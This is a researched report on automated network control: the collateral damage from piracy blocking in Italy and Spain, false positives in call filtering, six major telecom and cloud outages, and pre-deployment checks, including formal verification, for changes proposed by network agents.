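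An agent might also have served the fire crew better than Verizon's billing system did, by recognising a command vehicle at a major wildfire and restoring its data speed within seconds, without waiting for an account manager. But it would have needed permission to override the plan and a goal that gave more weight to emergencies than to selling an upgrade. That goal may be the closest thing such a system has to a written rule, and the operator would normally keep it private.

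## What happens when blocking is automated?

When an operator blocks a video call instead of slowing it, the caller gets nothing rather than a poor picture, and often gets no explanation.

Operators block traffic to stop attacks, obey courts and regulators, and protect customers from fraud. They use software because the lists of what to block are long and can change within minutes. In the biggest recent mistakes, the software blocked exactly what was on its list, but the list was wrong. An operator that checked only whether its equipment had followed the list would have missed the error.

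### Addresses, names and numbers

Every website has an IP address, a number that routers use to deliver packets. An operator can block a site by dropping everything sent to its address, but many sites may share that address. Cloudflare, for example, runs servers that stand in front of its customers' websites to speed them up and absorb attacks. Starzak of Cloudflare says in TechRadar's *La Liga's war on piracy is breaking the internet in Spain* that some of the company's addresses have "hundreds of thousands, or even millions of domains behind them". A browser names the site it wants only after contacting the address, so a router that drops every packet to the address cuts off all the sites there.

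Some addresses host only one domain, so blocking one of them does not affect anyone else. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) found that this was true of almost half the addresses on a set of security blocklists.

An operator can also block a domain name, such as example.com. Before a phone connects to a site, it looks up the site's address in a directory called the domain name system (DNS), and the operator's DNS server can withhold the address or return a different one. This leaves other sites at the same address reachable, but users can get around the block by using someone else's DNS server. Blocking a single name may also still affect millions of people.

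A phone company can refuse any call that displays a particular number, but callers can forge that number, so a block may also stop calls from its real owner. The safest numbers to block are those that should never make calls. FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025) requires all American phone companies to block calls from a "do-not-originate" list, which may include invalid numbers, unassigned numbers, and numbers whose owners have asked for them to be blocked. Even this list needs constant updating, because a company may give an unused number to a new customer.

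### Thirty minutes in Italy

Italy's Piracy Shield platform is meant to stop illegal football broadcasts while the match is still on. Under a law of July 2023, copyright holders report an IP address or domain name through the platform, and internet providers must block it within 30 minutes. According to *90th Minute*, by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, the platform stores the evidence that the copyright holder attaches, but nobody at the provider or at AGCOM, the communications regulator, assesses the report before the block takes effect.

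In February 2024, soon after the platform launched, a block on one Cloudflare address made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. At launch, there was no procedure for asking AGCOM to lift a block.

On 19 October 2024, at 18:56, the sports streaming company DAZN, a copyright holder, mistakenly reported drive.usercontent.google.com, a domain name that Google Drive and YouTube depend on. Both services went down in Italy for several hours, and some effects lasted into the next day because DNS servers keep copies of old answers. AGCOM responded with a formal warning to take more care, published as *Diffida a DAZN e richiamo a tutti i soggetti obbligati* (2024).

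A change to the law that month let owners have a block lifted within five days if they could show that no illegal activity was taking place. The change also allowed blocks on addresses used "predominantly" for piracy, without defining the word. AGCOM doesn't publish the list of blocked addresses. Since 2025 it has offered a page for looking up one address at a time, but an owner has to suspect a block before looking.

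Because of the secrecy, Sommese and colleagues used a leaked list, which they checked against two lookup sites. In June 2025, 98.6 percent of its 10,918 addresses were still blocked. They then searched for websites that depended on the blocked addresses and names, and inspected those that responded. They found 510 sites that had nothing to do with streaming and were wholly or partly blocked at the time, and 665 more that blocks had affected earlier. The sites included those of a car mechanic, an accountant and a nunnery. The researchers couldn't classify many others, so the true number is probably higher.

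On average, the affected domains stayed blocked for about 320 days. Pirates abandon an address quickly, and a hosting company may then rent it to someone else while the block remains. The researchers found 453 addresses that came onto the leasing market only after Piracy Shield had blocked them, and 451 of those were still blocked. AGCOM lifted more than half of the domain blocks, but apparently to free up space. The platform could originally hold only 18,000 names, and the unblocked ones were mostly the oldest.

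Piracy Shield has kept growing. AGCOM extended it to films and television series in March 2025, and by October 2026 the totals had passed 121,000 domain blocks and 20,000 address blocks, according to Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026). AGCOM has also fined Cloudflare €14.25 million. Nemeroff and Terrell say in Cloudflare's own account, *Standing up for the open Internet*, that the fine came after the company resisted joining the platform and challenged it in court. An administrative court upheld the fine in June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative court dismissed Cloudflare's appeal and confirmed EUR 14.25 million fine*.

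DAZN made a mistake, while Cloudflare refused to take part, so their penalties aren't directly comparable. Still, a company looking at both cases would conclude that blocking too little is far riskier than blocking too much.

### Match days in Spain

Spain's blocks end much sooner than Italy's but reach many more sites. In December 2024 a Barcelona court ordered internet providers to block addresses used for illegal streams of LaLiga, the top men's football league. Spain's government told parliament that LaLiga and Movistar must give the providers an up-to-date list. The ruling names 123 addresses and lets the applicants add successors at their own discretion, according to coinerella's blog post *First, You Got To Get Mad*. LaLiga's president has put the number of blocked addresses at around 3,000 each weekend.

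Telefónica, which owns Movistar, broadcasts LaLiga matches and runs one of Spain's main networks. The same company therefore profits from the blocks, helps choose which addresses to block, and blocks them.

The best measurements come from *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*, by OONI, a nonprofit that tracks internet censorship with the help of volunteers. OONI mainly counted an address as blocked if more than 90 percent of attempts to reach it from a Spanish network in a given hour failed while it remained reachable from Germany. It then looked up which of 9.2 million popular domains used the blocked addresses.

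Between January and June 2026, the blocks affected 554,507 of those domains, or about 6 percent. In many match hours, blocking between 4 and 20 addresses affected more than 400,000 domains. The affected domains included the Australian Senate, UNICEF's Italian site and Australia's register for people who want to bar themselves from gambling. One address belonging to Squarespace, a website-building company, accounted for 18,592 domains, while 4,286 Amazon addresses accounted for only 11,647.

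The total includes the pirate sites themselves and some domains that visitors could still reach through another address. But volunteers tested only some of the addresses, and OONI thinks its figures understate the damage overall. Telefónica was among the most consistent at applying the blocks, which could reflect its commercial interest or simply obedience to the court.

Challenges to the ruling have largely failed. LALIGA's *Commercial Court No. 6 of Barcelona upholds the judgment* (2025) announced that the court had dismissed objections from Cloudflare and others, with no appeal possible. The court held that the objectors had not proved any damage, according to TorrentFreak's *Judge Confirms LaLiga’s Right to Block Cloudflare in Pursuit of IPTV Pirates*, but it decided this about nine months before the period OONI measured. Net neutrality rules don't help much either, because the Gobierno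 de España's *Respuesta del Gobierno* treats compliance with a court ruling as a permitted form of traffic management.

In May 2026 the lower house of parliament approved a non-binding motion on keeping court-ordered blocks proportionate (Congreso de los Diputados, *Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales*, 2026). The blocks resumed with the new season. In October, Bustos (2026) reported in *LaLiga bloquea durante 115 horas un negocio en Alicante* that a consultant named Olivier Maras had gone 115 hours without access to his business. On 4 December, ADSLZone's *La piratería no entiende de fronteras y nuestra respuesta tampoco* (2026) reported that the blocks were still affecting sites unrelated to football.

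Carles Enric, who owns one such site, tried to find someone responsible. LaLiga suggested he contact Cloudflare. Vodafone replied that it was complying with the court and that there was "no effective, guaranteed or mandatory mechanism to prevent 'collateral damage'" or to tell users the real reason for a block (Insider Sport, 2026).

### The case for speed

A football match lasts about two hours, and few people will pay to watch it the next day, so a block that needed a week of legal procedure would protect almost nothing.

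OONI cites a LaLiga estimate that Spanish clubs lose €600–700 million a year to piracy, while Sommese and colleagues cite another of about €200 million. Any such estimate depends on how many illegal viewers would otherwise pay. The European Correspondent's *How Google Drive was partially blocked in Italy* (2024) reports that about three million people in Italy subscribed to illegal services in 2022, and that the head of the country's top league calls the fight against piracy "a battle for survival of the entire football system".

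Address blocking may also be the only practical method, as the European Union's intellectual property office said in a 2023 discussion paper summarised by OONI. Some hosting companies ignore complaints, and some pirate applications don't use domain names at all. A few servers can supply many pirate services, so blocking them can be effective. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests* describes early evidence that the Italian system has had some effect. However, many pirates move to new addresses. Of the 6,630 blocked names that Sommese and colleagues could follow, 4,039 later pointed to at least one new address that wasn't on the list.

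These arguments support blocking within minutes, but not leaving a block in place for 320 days. They also don't rule out a quick check before blocking. Software could count the known sites at an address in seconds and send any widely shared address to a person for review. The count would miss some sites, because nobody has a complete directory, but the check would almost certainly catch an address shared by 18,592 sites.

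The EU office recommended not blocking addresses known to be shared and ending each block when the event ends. Rights holders' serious objection to the first recommendation is that pirates would move to shared addresses for protection. The company that runs the address would then have to remove the pirate site itself, and quickly. For several years France took a slower route, in which the regulator verified each report and every block lasted a set time. Sommese and colleagues think the time limits probably explain why France had few complaints. France has since passed a bill that allows immediate blocking.

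### Filtering calls

Most unwanted calls aren't covered by a court order or official list, so phone companies use software to estimate which calls to block. The FCC allows this when the software relies on "reasonable analytics", but doesn't require it. A trained filter might base its estimate on how many calls a number makes, how long they last and how often people report the number. Filters for text messages can also use the wording and any links. A filter could mistake a school announcing a snow closure for a fraudster, because both make hundreds of short calls in a few minutes.

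Phone networks need filtering. The FCC cites $850 million in reported losses to phone fraud in a year, and an industry estimate that the average American consumer gets 13 spam or fraud calls a month. But operators don't appear to publish how often their filters block wanted calls, and the protections the FCC lists don't include a duty to publish that rate.

A made-up example shows why the missing figure matters. Suppose a network carries one billion calls a day, 5 percent of them unwanted. Its filter blocks 95 percent of the unwanted calls and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the rest.

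| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unwanted calls | 47.5 million | 2.5 million | 50 million |
| Wanted calls | 4.75 million | 945.25 million | 950 million |

The filter handles 99.3 percent of calls correctly, but it still blocks 4.75 million wanted calls a day, about 9 percent of everything it blocks. That is only 0.5 percent of wanted calls, but the number is large because wanted calls outnumber unwanted ones by 19 to 1. If only 1 percent of calls were unwanted, the same filter would block 4.95 million wanted calls a day, about a third of all its blocks.

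Suppose the operator makes the filter more cautious, so that it blocks only 0.1 percent of wanted calls but catches only 85 percent of unwanted ones. Wrongful blocks fall to 950,000 a day, while the unwanted calls that get through rise from 2.5 million to 7.5 million. The operator has a reason to prefer the stricter filter, because the people who receive spam are its own customers and the callers it blocks are often another company's.

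Most of the 4.75 million callers would never find out what happened. The other person's phone doesn't ring, so neither side has a reason to suspect a filter. According to MS Law Group, callers whose equipment shows a message have typically seen "Decline", which looks as if the other person rejected the call. The Cloud Communications Alliance points out that callers can't seek redress unless they know that their calls are being blocked and who is blocking them.

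A 2025 FCC order requires a company that blocks a call on an internet-based phone network because of its analytics to send back a specific code, 603+. The code displays as "Network Blocked" and includes the blocking company's contact details. That company must have a point of contact for disputes and give a status update within 24 hours. Subscribers can also ask for a list of calls blocked on their line, and separate rules protect emergency calls. A business with its own calling software should be able to use the code, but someone with an ordinary phone may never see it.

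Some companies label a call "spam likely" and let it through, which can have much the same effect as blocking if nobody answers. The FCC's 2020 order, which appears in a document from ACA International (2021), set no redress requirements for labels. USTelecom's *Best Practices Relating to Redress Requests*, guidance from an industry association, covers both labels and blocks.

### Finding and undoing mistakes

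People have to know about a block before they can seek redress. Sommese and colleagues contacted a Portuguese hosting company that had rented an address on the Italian blocklist. The company had noticed that it lost email contact with its Italian customers and had asked for a new address, but it didn't know about the block. It could have found the cause in a published list. A list would also help someone like an accountant with one Italian client, who may not otherwise realize they are blocked. Publication would probably not help pirates evade blocks, which may be AGCOM's concern, because pirates already know they are blocked when all their viewers disappear at kick-off.

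A fast appeal matters most when a block is long or keeps coming back. Italy's five-day appeal is too slow for a shop that takes its orders online. In Spain, a site would be reachable again long before a five-day appeal ended, then blocked again at the next match. A successful appeal there would have to prevent future blocks as well as lift the current one.

A time limit on blocks helps people who never appeal, because the block ends without any action from them. Whoever wants to extend the block has to show that the address is still being used for piracy or fraud. Spain's experience shows that time limits aren't enough by themselves, since even a two-hour block on a shared address can cut off hundreds of thousands of sites.

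Regulators also need error counts, and complaints are a poor way to get them. In the phone example, suppose one in 1,000 wrongly blocked callers complains. The operator would receive 4,750 complaints about 52.25 million blocks, and could truthfully report that fewer than 0.01 percent of its blocks led to a complaint. If it picked 1,000 blocked calls at random and asked each intended recipient whether they had wanted the call, about 90 would say yes.

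## How has automated network control failed?

A wrongly blocked website or phone call affects few people at a time, but automated control can also fail across a whole network within minutes. Public accounts of six outages between 2019 and 2025 are detailed enough to show how. Three hit phone companies (AT&T in the United States, Rogers in Canada and Optus in Australia), and three hit Google, Amazon and Facebook, which run large networks between their data centres. This section covers cloud networks because their operators publish detailed accounts of their failures, and because they rely on the same routing and naming systems as phone companies.

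The outages at Google and Amazon began with errors in automated systems. The other four began with human error, and automated systems then spread the damage at AT&T, Facebook and Rogers. None of the six outages involved an LLM agent.

### Failures and changes

*Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) covers 103 post-mortems from two years at Google, which are reports that engineers write after a large failure of a kind they haven't seen before. In nearly 70 cases, the part of the network that failed was undergoing a management operation, such as installing software, upgrading a router or replacing a component.

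The operation wasn't always the cause, but chance can't explain so many failures during operations. Google scheduled 58 operations in a typical week. Even if each took eight hours, as some router upgrades did, fewer than three would be in progress at any moment across a global network. The figure of 58 leaves out some automated operations, though probably not enough to change the conclusion. The study can't show how risky a single change is, because Google didn't write a second post-mortem when the same failure happened again.

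About 80 percent of the failures lasted between 10 and 100 minutes. Google's target for its most important traffic allowed only a few minutes of downtime a month.

In one case, an automated system responded to another system's mistake and made the consequences much worse. Google had two long-distance networks, one mainly for traffic between data centres and one for traffic to users. Engineers were moving a bundle of links on the first network when the software that models it briefly combined the new layout with old routing information. The model then wrongly showed some addresses in more than one place. A second program, which allocates bandwidth, treated this as a failure of the first network and moved all of that network's traffic in several cities onto the second. The second network couldn't carry the extra load and dropped packets.

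### Outages that automation started

Google also uses software to prepare its data centres for maintenance, such as work on the power supply. The software moves or stops the programs on the machines involved. Some of those programs make up the network's control plane.

According to Google Cloud (2019), three faults combined on Sunday 2 June 2019. Google had configured the control programs to stop during maintenance, and had made the systems that ran them eligible for a rare type of maintenance. Neither setting normally did any harm. But the maintenance software also had a bug that let it shut down several independent systems at once, even in different cities. Events then unfolded as follows, in Pacific time:

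- 11:45: Maintenance began at one location. The software stopped control programs there and at several other locations.
- 11:47: An alert reached Google's engineers. Users began to lose service between 11:47 and 11:49.
- 13:01: The engineers had found the cause, and they halted the maintenance software.
- 14:03: A rebuilt configuration began to reach the network.
- 15:19: Capacity started to return.
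- 16:10: Full service resumed.

Google had designed the network to "fail static", meaning the data plane keeps following its last instructions if the control plane disappears. This worked for a few minutes, but then routes between some locations dropped out and the remaining links became congested.

Google's engineers needed more than an hour to find the cause because their diagnostic tools were competing with other traffic on the congested network. Some of them travelled to secure facilities built for emergencies, and Google lowered the priority of less critical traffic to free capacity. Halting the maintenance software didn't restore the network. Every copy of the control plane in several locations had stopped, so the configuration data was gone and the engineers had to rebuild it.

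Google normally runs several copies of its control software so that losing one does no harm. This protects against independent faults, but in this outage a single maintenance program could stop all the copies. A separate safeguard delayed recovery in three regions, where the control system for private connections had entered a state meant to protect working connections from bad changes. Engineers had to bring it out of that state by hand, and the connections returned at 16:30, 20 minutes after what Google called full service.

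The damage was very uneven. At Google's storage service, 96.2 percent of requests failed in the worst region and 0.7 percent in the least affected of the regions listed. The account is careful, but it doesn't explain why some regions lost packets from 11:38, seven minutes before the reported start of the maintenance.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a longer outage in October 2025. It began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its address in DNS. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB and updates them constantly, so people couldn't approve each change.

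One program, the Planner, repeatedly writes a new plan for which addresses each record should contain. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. AWS runs three so that the system keeps working if one fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two of them caused the outage:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then began updating records. Unusual delays slowed it down.
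2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. The second Enactor picked up one of these and quickly updated every record.
4. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
5. At the same moment, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check was now out of date.
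6. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and the record was left with no addresses at all.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying another plan. The automation had left itself unable to repair the record, so people had to fix it by hand.

The two Enactors had the same goal and did the same job, unlike the self-organizing loops, whose different goals led them to conflict over a handover setting. The Enactors conflicted because one acted on outdated information. An LLM agent that reads the network's state, reasons for a minute and then makes a change could fail in the same way if another agent changes something during that minute.

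DynamoDB's DNS record became empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. By 12:38 a.m. engineers had traced the problem to DNS, and by 2:25 they had restored the records. But the outage continued for almost 12 more hours because the recovery overwhelmed other automated systems.

One of these systems manages the physical servers that customers rent. It must check in with each server every few minutes, which it could not do while DynamoDB was unreachable. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to reconnect to so many servers at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting parts of the system, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 the system had regained contact with every server.

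New servers could now start, but a backlog delayed their network settings. Another automated system, which checks whether equipment is healthy, tested some of the servers before their settings arrived. It marked working equipment as faulty and removed it from service, then put it back when the next test succeeded. This switching overloaded the checker, which then removed more capacity. Engineers stopped the cycle at 9:36 by turning off the automatic removal.

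The failure also disrupted phone calls to companies that ran their call centres on Amazon Connect, and some callers heard busy tones or silence. For almost three hours, Amazon's customers also couldn't open or view support cases, one of their main ways of reporting trouble.

Afterwards, AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. It planned to fix the race condition between them and add protections against incorrect plans before turning them back on. Google had also halted its maintenance software until it could add safeguards. Neither company concluded that people should take over the work permanently, which is understandable because these systems make so many changes.

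### Human errors that automation spread

AT&T's outage on 22 February 2024 began with routine night work, according to the FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings*. An employee had misconfigured a new piece of network equipment, and another employee put it into service at 2:42 a.m. Central time. AT&T's procedures required a colleague to review the configuration first, but nobody had, and nothing in the system prevented installation without a review.

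Equipment further along lacked a control to contain the error and passed it on. This triggered "protect mode", an automated response that shuts connections to keep a fault from spreading into other systems. At 2:45, three minutes after the change, protect mode disconnected every device on the network nationwide.

The outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked more than 92 million voice calls. It also prevented more than 25,000 calls to 911, the US emergency number. A phone without service can usually still make emergency calls through any available network, but during the outage, affected phones could reach 911 only if they connected to another company's towers instead of AT&T's.

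AT&T took nearly two hours to remove the faulty equipment. Millions of phones then tried to register with the network at once, far more than its registration systems could handle. Engineers cut off access to congested systems and rebooted others. Registrations returned to normal at 12:30 p.m., but calls kept failing for several more hours, and full recovery took at least 12 hours.

AT&T restored FirstNet, its network for emergency workers, first, and the network's equipment was running again by 5:00 a.m. But AT&T didn't begin notifying FirstNet customers of the outage until 5:53. Its first public statement, at 7:05, said that "some" customers were experiencing interruptions, though the outage had cut voice and 5G data for all customers. At 2:10 p.m. AT&T announced it had restored service to everyone, but the FCC found that some 911 calls failed throughout the afternoon.

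Protect mode may have prevented worse damage, though the FCC does not estimate what the error would have done without it. But AT&T had not prepared the network to reconnect everyone after protect mode disconnected them. The FCC concluded in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024) that industry practices would probably have prevented or reduced the outage. These include testing a change in a laboratory, checking its results once it is live and having a written plan for reversing it. All had existed for almost a decade or more.

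On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, Facebook engineers issued a command meant to measure the spare capacity of the backbone, the network between the company's data centres. The command disconnected the entire backbone instead. Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) explains that an automated audit tool should have stopped the command but had a bug. Communications of the ACM noted that the company never published the command or described the bug.

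A safety rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites answer DNS requests, and each one withdraws its routes from the internet if it can't reach the data centres. The rule is sensible when one site loses its connection, because other sites can answer instead. With the backbone down, every site withdrew its routes at once, and the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp.

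Martinho and Strickx, in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, described the outage as seen from Cloudflare's network. They saw a burst of routing changes at about 15:40 UTC, and Facebook's domain name stopped resolving about ten minutes later. Apps and people kept retrying, which sent DNS services around the world about 30 times as many requests as usual. Facebook's routes began to return at about 21:00, and its domain name resolved again at 21:20.

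Facebook spent most of those five and a half hours getting access to the equipment. The outage had cut off the engineers' normal remote connection and its backup, and the loss of DNS had broken many of their diagnostic tools. Facebook sent people to the data centres, where security measures made it slow to enter the buildings and hard to modify the routers. It then restored services gradually, because a sudden surge in traffic and electricity use could have caused new failures. It had practised this in drills, but never for the loss of the whole backbone. A Meta engineer's talk, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), gives the total as about six hours.

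Rogers lost its means of repair in the same way during its outage on 8 July 2022. The outage cut off more than 12 million customers, including home internet users, mobile subscribers and the Interac payment service. The fullest public account is the July 2024 report *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability*, which the consultancy Xona Partners wrote for the CRTC, Canada's telecoms regulator.

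At 4:43 a.m. Eastern time, during the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade, Rogers staff deleted a filter from a router while tidying up its configuration. The filter had limited how much routing information passed to the routers at the centre of the network. Without it, routers automatically forwarded far more than the central ones could hold. The network began failing within two minutes, and by 4:58 the central routers had stopped processing traffic. They lacked a common safeguard, a limit on how much routing information they would accept, which would have prevented the outage.

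An algorithm had already removed much of the human oversight. Rogers rated the first phase of the upgrade as high risk and later phases as medium. Its risk software lowered a change's rating if earlier changes had succeeded, so after several trouble-free phases it rated the sixth as low risk. Staff therefore didn't have to test the sixth phase in a laboratory, get approval from more senior people or examine it more closely.

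The earlier phases had gone well, but they involved different changes, so their success was poor evidence that deleting this filter would be safe. NGMN's plan to widen agents' limits gradually carries the same risk if an agent can get permission to change routing by making a thousand safe antenna adjustments.

Rogers engineers lost remote access to their equipment because the management network ran over the network that had failed. Many also lost phone and home internet service because they were Rogers customers. Almost five hours into the outage, the company was sending SIM cards from rival operators to its sites. Rogers evidently didn't yet know the cause at 6:00 a.m., when its technology chief warned two competitors of a possible cyberattack.

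Staff had also made more than one change that night, and they first suspected the wrong one. They concentrated on the central routers that had crashed rather than the routers that were flooding them, and took about 14 hours to find the cause. An LLM agent with access to the error logs might have found it much sooner, but an agent that reached the equipment through Rogers' network would have lost access too.

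Rogers handled the recovery better than AT&T later did. It limited how many phones could register at once, then lifted the limits when each region looked healthy. The outage ended around 7:00 the next morning, about 26 hours after it began.

Many Rogers customers couldn't call 911 because the network had only partly failed. The masts were still transmitting, so phones stayed connected to them instead of switching to another company's network, even though no call could get beyond the mast. If the masts had also stopped transmitting, more emergency calls might have succeeded.

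### A failure that normal service hid

At about 12:30 a.m. on 18 September 2025, engineers began upgrading a firewall at the Australian phone company Optus. The firewall filters traffic between parts of the network. The engineers isolated it without first redirecting the calls that passed through it. Ordinary calls took another route, so most customers did not notice the outage, but many calls to Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, did not get through.

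The Optus failure lasted about 13 hours. The Department of Infrastructure's *Optus situation report* (2025) gives an early count of 624 affected emergency calls in South Australia, Western Australia and the Northern Territory. Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* reports that the outage was linked to two deaths.

According to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*, Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, said the company's measurements had looked normal after the upgrade and that it didn't specifically monitor whether emergency calls got through.

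Overall measurements could easily miss such a failure. In the AT&T outage, about one in 3,700 blocked calls was an emergency call. If a network with a similar mix of calls lost every emergency call and nothing else, its overall rate of successful calls would fall by about 0.03 percentage points. An agent watching that rate would have no reason to reverse the change.

An independent review by Kerry Schott, a former director of Australia's national broadband company, found at least ten mistakes. RNZ (2025) reports that Optus gave its contractor, Nokia, incorrect instructions, and that Nokia then chose the wrong method for the upgrade. Like Rogers, Optus had rated its upgrade as low risk, according to TelSoc, an Australian telecoms association. Some phones also failed to switch to another network for emergency calls, and Schott called for an industry-wide investigation of this problem.

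AT&T's error went live because nobody reviewed it, but at Optus people did review the plan. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) lists the mistakes described in Schott's report, including one by three Nokia engineers who had reviewed the chosen method. Human approval is therefore weak protection when reviewers miss the same omission as the planners.

I find the Optus case the most worrying of the six for the oversight of agents. Automation played only a small part, but an agent could easily repeat the failure, since it harmed a small group of users while the operator's main figures stayed normal. The regulator sued Optus in July 2026, according to SBS News' *ACMA sues Optus over 2025 network outage and failed Triple Zero calls* (2026).

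### Outages in 2026

Large outages continued in 2026. On 14 January, Verizon's mobile network failed for at least ten hours, affecting millions of customers. Two weeks later, the FCC asked for evidence about the effects in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Information* (2026). In July, a failure at Telstra caused problems with emergency calls in Australia. SBS News' *Independent review finds Telstra failed to prioritise systems behind major network outage* (2026) reports the review's findings. Optus had another outage in September, which iTnews' *Optus outage attributed to hardware failure at exchange* attributes to faulty equipment.

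Neither of the two Australian explanations points to an AI agent. But official explanations can take months or years. The FCC took five months to publish its findings on the AT&T outage, and the public account of the Rogers outage took two years. An outage that an agent caused in late 2026 might not have an official explanation until 2027 or later.

### Six outages compared

These six cases can't show whether automation makes networks more or less reliable overall, because they are severe failures with detailed accounts, and faults that software repairs in seconds are rarely reported publicly. They do show how long the stages of a failure can take. At AT&T, recovery took about six times as long as reversing the change, and at AWS, it took more than five times as long as restoring the records.

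The times below are counted from the trigger. "Undo" means reversing the faulty change or stopping the faulty software, and "recover" means returning to normal service.

| Outage | Trigger | How it spread | Time to detect | Time to undo | Time to recover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, June 2019 | Maintenance software stopped control programs | One bug reached several locations, then routes dropped out | 2 minutes | 1 hour 16 minutes to halt the software; another hour before a rebuilt configuration went out | 4 hours 25 minutes |
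| Facebook, October 2021 | Maintenance command disconnected the backbone | Every DNS site withdrew its routes | Not published; Cloudflare noticed in about 10 minutes | About 5 hours 20 minutes | About 6 hours |
| Rogers, July 2022 | Staff deleted a routing filter | Routers flooded the central routers with routing information | Within 1 hour 17 minutes; about 14 hours to find the cause | More than 14 hours | About 26 hours |
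| AT&T, February 2024 | Staff installed misconfigured equipment | Protect mode disconnected every device | Not published; service failed after 3 minutes | Nearly 2 hours | At least 12 hours |
| Optus, September 2025 | Engineers isolated a firewall without redirecting calls | Emergency calls failed while ordinary calls took another route | About 13 hours | About 13 hours | 13 to 14 hours |
| AWS, October 2025 | Two copies of a program raced and emptied an address record | Dependent services failed, then recovery work overloaded other systems | Almost at once; 50 minutes to find the cause | 2 hours 37 minutes | About 14 hours 30 minutes for most services |

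## What can be caught before a change goes live?

AT&T's misconfigured equipment went live without the review it needed, and a bug in a checking tool let Facebook's command through. Operators can reduce this risk by running several different checks on an agent's proposed change before it reaches the live network.

Suppose an agent proposes to save electricity at a hillside site by switching off cell 12 from midnight to 5 a.m. and shutting down one of the two wired links that connect the site to the rest of the network. Hardly anyone uses cell 12 at night, so the proposal looks sensible.

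### Permission and syntax

A permission check compares the proposed change with a list of what the agent may do. It would stop this agent from changing cells in another city or blocking a website. Bilal and colleagues separate permission to propose a change from permission to carry it out, so an agent can draft settings that it isn't allowed to apply.

A list of permitted commands can't be used to tell good uses of a command from bad ones. Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, point out that the same command can repair a network in one state and damage it in another. For example, switching off a particular cell might be harmless on most nights but dangerous during a flood.

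A syntax check tests whether the equipment will accept the commands. It catches misspelt names and missing values, but Liu and colleagues note that the network can still behave wrongly after a device accepts a command. For example, an engineer can tell a router to filter a neighbour's routes using a rule that nobody has defined. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) reports that vendors don't document what their routers do in this and many similar situations.

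The hillside proposal passes both checks, because the agent may manage power at this site and has written its commands correctly.

### How formal verification works

Formal verification checks a property in every case that a mathematical model covers, rather than in a sample of cases. Batfish, a widely known tool for checking router configurations, works in four steps:

1. It translates the settings of every router, whatever the vendor, into a common form.
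2. It simulates the messages that routers exchange, and works out each router's forwarding table, which determines where the router sends each packet next.
3. It searches for any packet that would break a property the engineers have chosen.
4. If it finds one, it reports the packet, the path it took and the settings responsible.

Batfish represents large sets of packets as compact logical formulas and follows each set through the network. Testing packets one at a time would take far too long, because the addresses, port numbers and protocol number in an ordinary packet allow 2^104 combinations, or about 2 × 10^31.

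Suppose the operator requires that emergency calls reach the emergency centre even if any one link fails. A site has two links that back each other up, and a proposed change would leave it with only one. A verifier that tries each failure in turn finds that losing the remaining link would cut off the site, so it rejects the change and reports which link is the problem. If the operator had left out the words "even if any one link fails", the change would have passed.

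The agent submits a revised plan that keeps both links and switches off only cell 12. The verifier accepts it because router settings don't show which houses can receive cell 12's signal.

Checking failures one at a time becomes slow when several links can fail together. A network with 1,000 links has 1,000 single failures but 499,500 pairs. Some verifiers cover all the failures in one logical query, but their speed depends heavily on how the model is written. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever, 2026) compared two models that gave the same answers. On a network of 18 routers, one took 0.16 seconds and the other hadn't finished after 20 minutes.

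### What verification has prevented

The best evidence that verification works comes from Alibaba, which has used a verifier called Hoyan on its long-distance network since 2018. *New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that the verifier prevents on the order of ten incidents a year. Misconfiguration once caused 56 percent of the network's incidents and now causes 5 percent. If other incidents stayed equally common, misconfiguration incidents fell by about 96 percent, although Hoyan may not account for the whole drop.

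Hoyan at first checked mainly whether traffic could reach its destination. Li, Ye and colleagues (2024), also at Alibaba, report that after more than three years of these checks, 90 percent of the outages still caused by misconfiguration involved overloaded links. The traffic had a valid path but exceeded its capacity. Alibaba has since added checks on traffic load.

Few operators seem to use verification. Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, surveyed 30 network engineers and found that only 30 percent had tried to use it. The most common obstacle was tools that didn't support features their networks relied on. At Google, where most of the researchers work, the verification tool Batfish failed to process any of the 1,500 production configurations they tried.

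An alternative to modelling routers by hand is to run the vendors' own router software on ordinary computers and verify the forwarding tables it produces. This avoids the errors a hand-written model can contain. A copy of a 30-router section of Google's network took about three minutes to settle. But each run covers only one situation, and the method can miss hardware faults and bugs that depend on timing.

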